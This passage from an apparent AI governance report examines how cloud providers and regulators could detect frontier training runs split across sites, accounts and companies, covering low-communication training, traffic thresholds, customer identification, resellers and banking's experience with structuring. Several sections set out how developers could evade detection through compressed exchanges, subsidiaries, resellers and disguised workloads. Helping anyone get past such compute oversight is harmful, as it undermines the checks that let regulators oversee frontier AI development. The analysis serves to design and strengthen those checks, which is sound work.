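Developers have already trained models across several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the sites are not public. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. The usual motive is electricity, since several sites with a few hundred megawatts each are easier to find than one with several gigawatts.

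Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters at two sites. The calculation needs a few assumptions:

- Each site has a full copy of the model and processes half of the examples.
- The sites exchange one adjustment for every parameter, at two bytes each, without compression.
- They exchange adjustments after every step, and a step takes 20 seconds.
- The run lasts 90 days without interruption.

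These numbers are realistic for a frontier run. The cluster of 60,000 H100s in the earlier example does about 4 × 10^20 operations in 20 seconds. At six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to process about 67 million tokens, which is close to DeepSeek-V3's largest batch of 63 million.

The traffic at each site is then:

- 10^12 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes sent per exchange
- 2 terabytes sent + 2 terabytes received = 4 terabytes per exchange
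- 4 terabytes ÷ 20 seconds = 200 gigabytes per second
- 200 gigabytes per second × 7.776 × 10^6 seconds = about 1.6 × 10^18 bytes, or 1.6 exabytes, in 90 days

No provider could overlook this traffic. It averages 800 gigabits per second in each direction, while a typical business internet connection carries 10, by Epoch AI's figures. The link would need to be much faster if the chips had to wait for each exchange to finish. Epoch AI's plan for a much larger run across 23 sites allows exchanges to add at most 5 percent to the computing time. By that standard, each site in this example would need a link of 16 terabits per second to send its 2 terabytes in one second.

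A large company could afford such a link. Epoch AI estimates that a 4,800-kilometre network for its 23-site plan, with far faster connections, would cost about $410 million, or less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. But the company would have to lay or lease dedicated fibre, so the operator of each site would usually know where the other end is.

If the sites exchange adjustments only once every 500 steps, the same 4 terabytes pass through each site every 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours and 47 minutes). The average falls to 0.4 gigabytes per second and the 90-day total to about 3.1 petabytes. The total is still large, but the rate is only 1.6 gigabits per second in each direction, which doesn't need dedicated fibre.

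### Training that communicates rarely

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method for reducing communication, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. It uses two optimizers, the algorithms that decide how to adjust a model. Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for a set number of steps, using the first optimizer as usual. The sites then compare their copies with the shared version they started from and average the differences:

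Δ = (1/M) × the sum, over all M sites, of (shared model − site's model)

The second optimizer treats Δ as the result of a single large training step and uses it to update the shared model. Every site then receives the updated model and repeats the process. Each exchange carries as much data as before, but there are far fewer exchanges.

In the original experiments, models of about 150 million parameters performed nearly as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s around the world, connected by the internet. The machines at each location worked alone for about 38 minutes and then exchanged their results. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) puts the average exchange at 8.3 minutes, while Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized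 training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 7 minutes.

Covenant-72B itself is much larger, with 72 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s. In each round, the participants computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged adjustments to the model, which took about 70 seconds. They sent only the most important adjustments, rounded to a few possible values, which reduced the data more than 146-fold.

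With that compression, each participant would upload about 2 gigabytes per round. That would take more than two minutes at the upload limit Lidin and colleagues assume, 110 megabits per second, which doesn't quite fit the reported timing. Either way, the exchange was small enough for an ordinary internet connection.

Lidin and colleagues call their training run the largest collaborative one of its kind in both computation and model size. *DiLoCoX* (2025) had earlier described pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second network. Lidin and colleagues evidently don't count that run, perhaps because they compare only runs by separate participants over the internet.

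Google has tested the idea between its own sites, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes how the software divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at every step while the chips continue computing. This should produce fairly steady traffic instead of a burst every few hours. Models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as with conventional training.

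The table below applies these reductions to the two-site example. Covenant-72B's 146-fold compression is relative to four-byte numbers, so it counts as 73-fold here. The last row uses Scher and Thiergart's estimate that developers could probably reduce both the frequency and the size of exchanges about 100-fold.

| Method | Data through each site per exchange | Average rate | Total in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
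| Exchange at every step | 4 TB every 20 seconds | 200 GB/s | 1.6 EB |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 4 TB every 2 hours 47 minutes | 0.4 GB/s | 3.1 PB |
| Covenant-72B's schedule and compression | 55 GB every 10 minutes | 91 MB/s | 0.7 PB |
| Scher and Thiergart's estimate | 40 GB every 33 minutes | 20 MB/s | 0.16 PB |

The figures in the lower three rows are extrapolated from much smaller models, and the full savings may not carry over to larger ones. For instance, Scher and Thiergart's compression figure comes from research on fine-tuning, which typically changes a model less than pre-training does.

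According to Epoch AI, dividing a DiLoCo run among eight locations reduces performance about as much as cutting its computation by a third. By a rough extrapolation, training across 10,000 locations would take six times as much computation as training at one to get the same result. However, Kryś and colleagues cite research in which DiLoCo's results improved as models got larger and in some settings were better than those of ordinary training.

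Training runs over the internet are still small. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest frontier models. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training, and at those rates they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will this decade. It thinks the methods would work at that scale but expects the groups running them to have trouble assembling enough chips.

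That forecast is about volunteers and small companies that pool their hardware. Kryś and colleagues call this "decentralised" training, and use "distributed" for training in which one company coordinates several data centres of its own or its provider's. A company that already rents tens of thousands of chips at each of two sites has no such shortage. Google's tests suggest that low-communication methods are useful to large developers too, because the failure of one chip no longer stops the whole run.

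### Whether the remaining traffic is enough

Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that a provider could still detect a divided training run. Even if the data exchanged were reduced 1,000-fold, they write, a frontier model would still need to exchange a large amount. The exchanges would come at regular intervals, making them easier to recognise. Because a training run normally has no reason to communicate with the outside, a provider could treat as suspicious any workload that resembles training and exchanges data with another site.

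One proposal is to set a threshold for the data exchanged between two workloads. The threshold would be the size of a frontier model multiplied by the expected number of updates, lowered by a few orders of magnitude for safety. A developer can add traffic to a training run but can't remove the traffic that the training needs, so the run will still exceed a threshold set below that minimum.

The argument is sound if the provider knows the minimum. In the two-site example, a threshold of one-thousandth of the conventional volume would be 1.6 petabytes over 90 days. The run that exchanges data every 500 steps would exceed it, at 3.1 petabytes, but the two runs that also compress their adjustments would fall below it. To cover every row of the table, the provider would need a threshold of around 0.1 petabytes, or an average of 13 megabytes per second. Example Labs, the fictional customer with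 4,000 accelerators, moved more than four times that volume in one month for its own purposes.

A low threshold is less of a problem if the provider applies it only to customers who could be training a frontier model, because there are few enough of them for the provider to ask each one where its data is going. Seferis and Fist's method includes such a filter, considering only workloads with enough computation, speed and network capacity to be training. The method works best against a run divided between two or three large sites. If developers could divide a frontier run into hundreds of small parts, no single part would attract attention, which Seferis and Fist acknowledge would make detection harder.

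The evidence for their argument also predates some of the runs described above. They cite low-communication experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers and leave open whether the approach would scale. Covenant-72B is 72 times as large as the largest of those models, and it still exchanged data at regular intervals, as they expected. However, Google's newer method would probably replace these bursts with a constant stream, so the provider would have to rely more on the volume and destination of the traffic than on its timing.

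Seferis and Fist identify one kind of training that their method would miss, in which sites exchange almost no data. Some researchers have trained a model's experts separately and combined them at the end. If this worked for frontier models, the sites would need to exchange data only at the beginning and end of the run, leaving no regular traffic to detect. Seferis and Fist note that the experiments so far are not comparable to frontier training.

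Kryś and colleagues are more doubtful. They agree that a provider might detect a divided training run from the volume of data and the addresses at the other end, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. They note that INTELLECT-1 exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and think developers could probably disguise such a pattern. They also think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

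The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Seferis and Fist assume that providers report large workloads to each other or to a central body, and Kryś and colleagues say this reporting is missing. Investigators with records from both ends could check whether two clusters were busy during the same weeks and whether the data leaving one matched the data arriving at the other. A provider with records from only one end sees a customer exchanging data with an address in another company's cloud, which is common. Seferis and Fist have the better case for sites that belong to the same provider, since that provider already has both sets of records.

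Reinforcement learning is a harder case for both papers because it involves long periods of inference. Kryś and colleagues note that it can involve 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, so the software updates the model much less often than in pre-training. The chips that generate attempts send back only text and scores, so they don't take part in the heavy exchange of adjustments. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained this way, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI. The generating machines still needed new copies of the model from time to time. To a provider, a site that downloads new versions of a model and sends out text looks like an ordinary inference service whose owner updates the model often.

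An inspector could physically limit this traffic instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart propose giving each group of about 128 chips fast internal links but a very slow connection to everything else. Their example limit is 1 megabit per second in each direction, which is slightly more than text inference needs and about a hundredth of what they expect low-communication training of a model like Llama 3.1 to need. Loading that model through such a connection would take about 75 days, so the operator would have to open a faster one occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. They designed this limit for agreements between countries that don't trust each other, and a commercial cloud would be very unlikely to accept it for its ordinary customers.

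### Backups, copies and other innocent traffic

Companies have many ordinary reasons to move large amounts of data between sites. They back up files, keep copies of databases in several regions, send new models to the data centres that serve their users, and copy training data to wherever they have rented chips.

Backups of a model in training produce the traffic most similar to that of training split between sites. If a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters at one site and copies it to a second site every three hours, it sends 2 terabytes each time and about 1.4 petabytes in 90 days. In the two-site example with 500 steps between exchanges, each site sends about 1.6 petabytes, also 2 terabytes at a time and at nearly the same intervals. A provider that looked only at outgoing traffic could not distinguish the backups from the two-site training.

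Incoming traffic helps distinguish a backup from training across several sites. A backup sends data in one direction, while sites that train together each send and receive about the same amount. The other end of a backup is also usually storage, with no accelerators running. A provider that owns both sites can check its own records to see whether this is the case.

Dataset copies are also mostly one-way, and a developer usually makes them before or early in a run. Text takes up little space. At 67 million tokens per step, the two-site run would process about 26 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 55 terabytes at Scher and Thiergart's figure of 17 bits per token. Image and video collections can be far larger, and a developer may stream them to the chips throughout the run. That steady inflow could resemble one half of a low-communication exchange, but little data would flow the other way.

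Databases that accept changes at several sites send data in both directions for months, as do some scientific projects that divide a simulation between computing centres. Traffic alone may not distinguish these from training, so the provider would need the telemetry classifiers described above to judge what the machines at each end were doing.

Training across several sites is often legitimate. When a provider finds that two clusters are exchanging adjustments to a model, it should add their operations together before comparing the total with a threshold. Whether the developer has broken a rule depends on what it reported.

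The Example Labs case shows why the provider needs to keep records of when transfers happen as well as their totals. In its month of use, the company brought in 400 terabytes, mostly in the first two days, and sent out 30. A likely explanation is that it loaded a dataset and later saved its results. But 30 terabytes is also enough to send the adjustments for a 100-billion-parameter model 150 times, or about once every four hours during the 26-day job, and the 400 terabytes could easily include the same amount received in return. The monthly totals on an invoice fit both explanations. An hourly record would distinguish them, because it would show either one large upload at the end of the job or 150 transfers of 200 gigabytes, each with a matching transfer in the other direction.

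## Adding up one customer's use across sites, accounts and companies

A compute threshold applies to all of a model's training, wherever the developer did it, but cloud providers keep records by account and machine. Someone therefore has to decide which records belong to the same customer and add them up. Matching the records is much harder than adding them up when the accounts are in different names or with competing providers.

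Adding up a customer's use is easiest when the customer uses several sites of one provider. Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s in Virginia and 10,000 in Oregon for 60 days. At 34 percent utilisation, that comes to 3.5 × 10^25 operations in Virginia and 1.7 × 10^25 in Oregon, or 5.2 × 10^25 in total. The provider bills the same customer for both rentals and can check its own network records to see whether the two clusters exchanged data. Egan and Heim suggest an early warning at 50 percent of the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, the combined total would trigger that warning, but neither site's total would.

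A customer may also have several accounts with the same provider. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for recognising a single company that acts as several customers. They think providers probably do this already, to stop people from getting around their terms of service.

### Five rentals at three providers

For a harder case, suppose the fictional Example Labs has grown and now uses five 30-day rentals, each of about 28,700 H100s. At 34 percent utilisation, each rental comes to 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The other companies are fictional too.

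| Rental | Provider | Name on the account | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Example Labs | 1–30 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | Alder | Sample Research, a subsidiary | 31–60 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | Birch | Example Labs | 61–90 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 | Birch | Northern Compute, a reseller | 91–120 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 5 | Cedar | Example Labs | 91–120 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

The total is 1.25 × 10^26 operations, above a threshold of 10^26. No rental reaches the threshold alone, and no provider hosts more than half of it. If the three providers pooled their records and matched customers by legal name, they would find the three rentals by Example Labs, which total 7.5 × 10^25 operations. If they also knew who owned Sample Research, they would get 10^26, exactly the threshold. They would find the full amount only if Northern Compute named its customer.

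Example Labs may not be trying to avoid a rule. Chips are scarce, companies have subsidiaries for many legal and tax reasons, and Anthropic openly buys computing power from at least four suppliers. Example Labs may also have trained five separate models or spent part of the time on inference.

### Working out who is behind an account

Egan and Heim list the details a provider might ask for. For the company, these include its name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, board members and tax number. For each important manager and owner, they include a full name with any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. The provider would then check the answers against government registers at home and abroad. It could also compare the payments, sign-ins and traffic it already records.

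| Detail | How the provider can check it | Why a match can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name, company number, tax number | Official registers and documents | A subsidiary has different ones, so the provider can miss a link |
| Directors and senior managers | Identity documents, and registers in countries that publish them | One person may sit on the boards of unrelated companies |
| Beneficial owners | Mostly the customer's own statement and documents | An investor may own part of two competitors |
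| Bank account or card | The payment itself | One company may pay for another's project |
| Internet addresses used to sign in | The provider's own logs | Unrelated companies may share an office or a network service |
| Traffic between two accounts | The provider's own network records | Business partners exchange data too |

The right-hand column is a judgement about each kind of evidence and isn't based on tests. A provider can verify a company's name and observe its payments and traffic, but it has the most trouble establishing who owns the company, which would link Sample Research to Example Labs.

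The US Treasury defines a company's beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control over it or owns at least 25 percent of it. In late 2023, it looked as if information about these owners would soon be easy to get. Heim and Egan (2023) noted in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce, that from January 2024 companies would have to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), so a cloud customer would have the details ready.

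In March 2025, little more than a year after the reporting rule took effect, FinCEN exempted about 99 percent of the companies it had covered, according to *Illicit Finance* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. In August 2026 FinCEN issued a final rule that ended the requirement for US companies, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes. The register would have been little help to cloud providers in any case, because FinCEN's pilot programme gave access to only six federal law enforcement agencies, three of which later left the pilot.

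A US provider therefore has to ask the customer who owns it and examine whatever documents it supplies. The provider can afford to do this thoroughly for a handful of very large customers. At $2 an hour per chip, each rental in the example costs about $41 million, and an investigation of the owners would cost a small fraction of that. The provider could not afford the same investigation for every customer with a few dozen GPUs.

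Linking accounts by ownership can also group companies that operate separately. An investor who owns 30 percent of each of two competing developers is a beneficial owner of both under the 25 percent test. A register that added the developers' usage together might show a training run over the threshold when neither had come close to it. Shared ownership should therefore prompt a check on whether the two companies work together, for instance by looking for traffic between their machines.

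### Resellers

Egan and Heim want providers to investigate sublessors, the companies that rent capacity from a customer. In the example, Birch would have to ask Northern Compute who used its 28,700 H100s, and the answer may be another reseller.

Once resellers also report, a register may count the same machines twice. Birch reports 2.5 × 10^25 operations for Northern Compute, and Northern Compute reports the same operations for Example Labs. If the register links Northern Compute to Example Labs and adds both reports, its total will be 1.5 × 10^26 instead of 1.25 × 10^26. Including the owner's reservation number in both reports would prevent this.

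A reseller can also look like one very large customer. If 50 unrelated companies each rent 600 H100s through Northern Compute, the owner of the machines sees one customer with 30,000. Only the reseller's records can show that no single user is large.

### The method of Seferis and Fist

In March 2026 Seferis and Fist published the most complete method so far for combining a customer's workloads, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. They start from five assumptions:

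1. Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. They say the precise number isn't important.
2. Providers can record the main measurements of each workload, such as hardware, time, power and traffic, without looking at code or data.
3. Providers can identify their customers, and so know who runs which workload.
4. Providers may report large workloads and their owners to each other or to a central body. This happens only in part today, and Seferis and Fist consider the obstacle mainly political.
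5. Developers want to finish a model in a reasonable time. A typical run takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist take 18 months as the maximum.

Seferis and Fist aim to force any developer who wants to train a frontier model unnoticed to take at least three years. They call that outcome "effectively safe" because the rest of the field will have advanced by then. They consider it infeasible to stop a determined developer from ever training such a model.

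The method first sorts each workload into one of three groups. It uses three limits: C for total operations, R for operations per second, and B for the speed of the connections between nodes.

- A workload is "training" if the customer declares it as training, or if it reaches all three limits.
- It is "potentially training" if it reaches one or two of them.
- It is "non-training" if it reaches none.

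For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 in this step, so that the method keeps the parts of a divided run. On H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at 34 percent utilisation, 10^24 operations cost about $1.7 million. Many companies with no interest in frontier training spend that much.

The method then combines the workloads, with C now set at the legal threshold:

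1. Take one customer's identifier and the list of its workloads.
2. Choose a period and keep the workloads in it that could be training.
3. Find workloads that follow one another. Add their operations, and divide by their total time to get a rate.
4. Find workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, D. Add these too.
5. Combine workloads of both kinds.
6. Mark the customer "to-be-inspected" if the total reaches C or the rate reaches R in any of these sums. Repeat for every other period.

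If all five rentals in the example have the same identifier, rentals 1, 2, 3 and 5 form a sequence that totals 10^26 operations. If rentals 4 and 5 exchange enough data, rental 4 is also counted, which raises the total to 1.25 × 10^26 operations, an average of 1.2 × 10^19 per second over 120 days.

A provider can use a standard scheduling algorithm to find the largest sequence of workloads, because adding a workload never lowers the total. This avoids checking every possible combination, which would be slow because 40 workloads have about a trillion subsets.

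A more practical problem is that the list contains only workloads that are running or that the customer has submitted for later. On day 91 of the example, rentals 1 to 3 have ended, so they are no longer on it. The providers would have to keep finished rentals on the list for at least as long as a training run might take, which Seferis and Fist assume is 18 months. Providers keep billing records for that long but often delete detailed telemetry sooner.

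### What the rate limit catches

Seferis and Fist want R low enough that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three to four years. For 10^26 operations in three years, the limit is:

- 3 years = 9.47 × 10^7 seconds
- 10^26 ÷ 9.47 × 10^7 = 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second
- one H100 at 34 percent utilisation does 3.37 × 10^14 operations per second
- 1.06 × 10^18 ÷ 3.37 × 10^14 = about 3,100 H100s

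Each rental in the example runs at 9.6 × 10^18 operations per second, nine times the limit. Alder could therefore flag Example Labs during rental 1, or even at booking, without adding anything up or asking another provider.

The same holds for any run in consecutive parts that reaches 10^26 operations in under three years, because its fastest part must exceed R. This is the method's greatest strength. Pooled records are still needed when parts of a run take place at different providers at the same time. They are also the only way to find out, after an alarm, whether a customer is near the threshold.

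Most of the customers flagged under R won't be training a model that reaches the threshold. In the earlier example, Example Labs' job on 3,920 H100s used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or 3.5 percent of the threshold, but the method would have flagged it because it ran at 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second. A company running a chatbot on 4,000 H100s could also be flagged, because a workload needs to reach only one limit to count as potentially training.

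The number of customers depends on how providers count operations. The sorting step uses "theoretical" operations, and a provider that took this to mean the chip's peak speed would count a customer as reaching the limit with far fewer chips.

| Basis of the rate limit | H100s at the limit | Most customers of that size per million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, 34% utilisation | 3,100 | 320 |
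| Four years, 34% utilisation | 2,400 | 425 |
| Three years, 16-bit peak speed | 1,100 | 940 |

No provider publishes how many customers it has of each size, so any estimate is rough. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was a minority of the world's total, so everyone else probably had at least as much. If other customers rent 1 to 3 million H100-equivalents in blocks above the limit, averaging 10,000 each, the method would flag 100 to 300 customers. Heim and Egan judged in 2023 that fewer than a dozen organisations trained models at the scale of 10^26 operations. If that were still the number, 4 to 12 percent of flagged customers would be training at that scale.

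A company doesn't have to be a leading developer to rent 1,400 B200s, which do about the same work as 3,100 of the older H100s. That is only a twelfth of the 38,000 H100s needed to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Customers in the middle may therefore be more common than Egan and Heim expected. They thought most customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more, because frontier models need so much more computation than others. That was plausible in 2023.

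A few hundred alarms are manageable if each one leads to a phone call. Seferis and Fist assume that a false alarm is a small burden, since only a few providers and companies are involved, and they prefer unnecessary inspections to missed training runs. But the number of alarms would grow. They cite estimates that reaching a given capability takes about a third as many operations each year. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to keep up, R would fall to about 350 H100s after two years.

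### How far the argument holds

Seferis and Fist list the ways a developer might divide or disguise a training run and argue that their method would catch each one. They did not test it on a provider's records or on simulated customers, so nobody has measured its error rate.

The method starts with a customer's identifier. In the example, the five rentals are under three names, so a provider would run the method three times and never add Example Labs' operations to Sample Research's. Seferis and Fist address this by assuming that providers can identify customers, and they list names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses as support. Providers do collect these, but a name doesn't establish who controls the company. Ansari considers identity checks technically straightforward for one provider but difficult to coordinate between providers.

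The assumption of fewer than ten providers holds for frontier training but not for the rate limit, because many smaller clouds can host 3,100 H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, so 3,100 would need roughly 3.4 megawatts. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Most of those held no AI chips at the time, but a system that combined records from only the ten largest companies could miss many rentals above the limit.

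Rahman and Tajdari also object that the defence against compute structuring relies on each provider classifying its workloads correctly, and fails if customers can disguise training as something else. The objection is weaker against this method than they suggest. The sorting step is based on how much computation a workload does and how fast, and a disguise can't reduce the operations or the traffic that training needs, so a disguised run above the limits would still be classed as "potentially training".

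However, the objection still applies after customers have been flagged. An inspector with 300 flagged customers needs some way to tell training from inference, and the obvious tool is a classifier, which a customer might defeat by disguising its workload.

The method cannot detect some training. Removing the safety training from a published model takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to make it, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that no limit set for frontier training would catch this.

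### Pooling the records

Governments and providers could combine records from several companies in a central register, through an industry-run clearing house, or by matching coded identifiers.

The simplest way to add up a customer's use is to keep a central register. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for cloud providers to report how much computing power developers use, and for chip makers and sellers to report each transfer of AI chips. The authority keeping the register could check the two sets of reports against each other. If sellers reported that a company had bought 60,000 chips and the company accounted for the use of only 30,000, the authority could ask about the rest and inspect the site. An authority with legal powers could also require resellers to name their customers.

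Heim and Egan proposed a lighter version, in which the Commerce Department would collect figures every six months on how much computing power customers in each region had contracted. A sharp rise in below-threshold rentals by customers in one country might be an early sign of structuring. Such figures could reveal a trend but not a particular training run. All five rentals in the example fit into 120 days, so they could begin and end between two collections.

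Scher and Thiergart describe a register that avoids identity matching. Each data-centre operator lists its workloads and shows that enough of its chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. Inspectors could confirm some entries by rerunning part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust. If the operator of a site with 30,000 H100s accounted for 95 percent of its chip-hours over 90 days, the remaining 5 percent could have done about 3.9 × 10^24 operations at 34 percent utilisation, too few for a frontier model. But 26 such sites would together leave 10^26 operations unexplained. The register is much more demanding than asking about large customers, and it suits agreements between countries better than ordinary cloud regulation.

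Providers in an industry clearing house would exchange the information themselves. Seferis and Fist think providers might do this voluntarily before any regulator exists. US competition law is an obstacle, because Alder, Birch and Cedar compete for the same customers and each would learn how much a customer buys from the others. Egan and Heim note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns, and they recommend that the two agencies issue similar guidance for computing power. Heim and Egan add that the problem would also be smaller if information went only from companies to the government.

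The third design lets providers find shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Both papers by Egan and Heim suggest a technique called private set intersection. One common version works like this:

1. Alder and Birch each convert the tax numbers of their large customers into long numbers, using the same public formula.
2. Each scrambles its long numbers with a secret key and sends them to the other.
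3. Each scrambles the numbers it receives with its own key. The order of the keys makes no difference, because (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a, where h is the long number and a and b are the keys.
4. They compare the results. A customer on both lists has the same code twice, and all other codes remain unreadable.

The scrambling must use secret keys because there are so few large AI developers. If Alder used only the public formula, Birch could apply it to the tax numbers of the 50 most likely companies and identify most of the companies on Alder's list.

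The technique finds only exact matches. Sample Research and Example Labs have different tax numbers, so their codes don't match. To link them, the providers need to trace ownership first and use the parent company's number. They also need to add up the operations separately, since a match shows only that both providers serve the customer.

Heim and Egan would limit the exchange to customers close to the threshold. In the example, each account is at 25 percent of the threshold, so a list that started at 50 percent would be empty. To be sure of catching a run split equally among ten accounts, the list would have to start at 10 percent.

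| Design | Who learns what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government register | The authority sees each large customer's total | It holds sensitive data on every large developer |
| Industry clearing house | Providers may learn about rivals' customers | Competition law, and no power over companies that stay out |
| Coded matching | Providers learn only which customers they share | It misses subsidiaries and resellers without prior identity checks |

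For a national rule, the government register has the best chance of working, because only an authority can compel resellers and small cloud providers to take part. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with customer identifiers to protect privacy. That would protect mid-sized customers, but anyone who saw an entry for 1.7 million H100s would guess the customer's name.

### What banks' experience suggests

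American banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They must file a report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is an offence called structuring, even if the money is legal, and compute structuring is named after it.

Banks filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's portal, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a critic of the reporting law, makes a harsher comparison in the title of *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026). He also criticizes FinCEN for not releasing all the data needed to judge the law.

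Other figures are more favourable. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* reports that in fiscal 2025, almost 89 percent of the US tax service's criminal investigations had a bank report on the main suspect, and 11.7 percent began with one. These include both suspicious activity reports and cash reports. The figures don't prove that the reports were decisive, but they suggest that the records are more useful for following up a suspicion than for raising one. That is a reason to have cloud providers keep good records and answer questions rather than send everything to a government.

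One problem with the cash reports is that regulators set the threshold in 1972 and never raised it. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have reduced the number of reports by at least 90 percent in each year since 2014. Prices took 51 years to rise about sevenfold, but the computation used to train frontier models, at its recent pace, grows that much in about 17 months.

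In banking, GAO found that the rules for adding up transactions were sometimes unclear to the institutions that had to apply them. Some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people were useless. A cloud register that treated a reseller's 50 customers as one would produce the same kind of report.

False alarms did the most harm. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, audited cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015 in which the tax service had seized money for suspected structuring (*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, 2017). The money was legal in 91 percent of the 278 sampled investigations where auditors could determine its source, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. In 231 cases (83 percent), the auditors also found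 no tax violation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017). The government kept $17.1 million from those cases.

The tax service had relied mainly on the pattern of deposits, and in most cases it interviewed the owners only after seizing their money. In 54 investigations the owners gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had considered it. In October 2014 the service changed its policy and stopped pursuing money from legal sources except in special circumstances. The number of investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year.

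Some of the owners may really have split their deposits to avoid a report, so these cases may not all have been false alarms, strictly speaking. But the law was meant to find criminals, and the pattern of deposits mostly identified shopkeepers and other legitimate businesses. The sample covers only cases that ended in a seizure, so it can't show how often a suspicious pattern was innocent in general.

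Renting from several clouds is at least as ordinary as making several deposits, so an authority that found the five rentals in the example should ask Example Labs for an explanation before it acts. Cutting off a customer's cloud access is like seizing its money. At $2 an hour per chip, Example Labs would lose about $9.6 million of computing time if it went one week without the machines in a single rental, not counting any damage to the training run.

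Banking also shows that customers' behavior under an unenforced rule reveals little about how they will behave once it is enforced. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirement, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim recount that after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply and customers made more effort to avoid them. Developers have had little reason to structure their computing so far, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that they wouldn't do it under an enforced threshold.

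## What the law requires providers to check and report

No U.S. federal rule now in force appears to require cloud providers to tell the government that a customer is training a large AI model. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, for foreign customers only, but had not finalized it more than a year later.

The rule that matters most to data-centre operators today is an export-control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence when a data centre abroad supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. With one exception, the requirement applies regardless of what those companies use the computing power for.

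### Identity checks for foreign customers

President Trump signed the first order on the subject, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked American targets from them and moved on before investigators could trace them. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and record their names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. Providers had no new duties until the department wrote those rules.

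President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added AI training to this plan. It required companies that were developing models above a compute threshold, or that owned very large clusters, to report directly to the government. It also directed the Commerce Department to make US providers report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

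Until Commerce chose its own criteria, a provider would have had to report a foreign customer's training run only if the run took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster in a single data centre that exceeded the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The 60,000 H100s in the earlier example would fall below that threshold in 16-bit arithmetic.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers and cluster owners to report quarterly under the first part of the order. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

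### The proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's proposed rule for cloud providers drew on both orders. It would mainly require a "Customer Identification Program" for foreign customers, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

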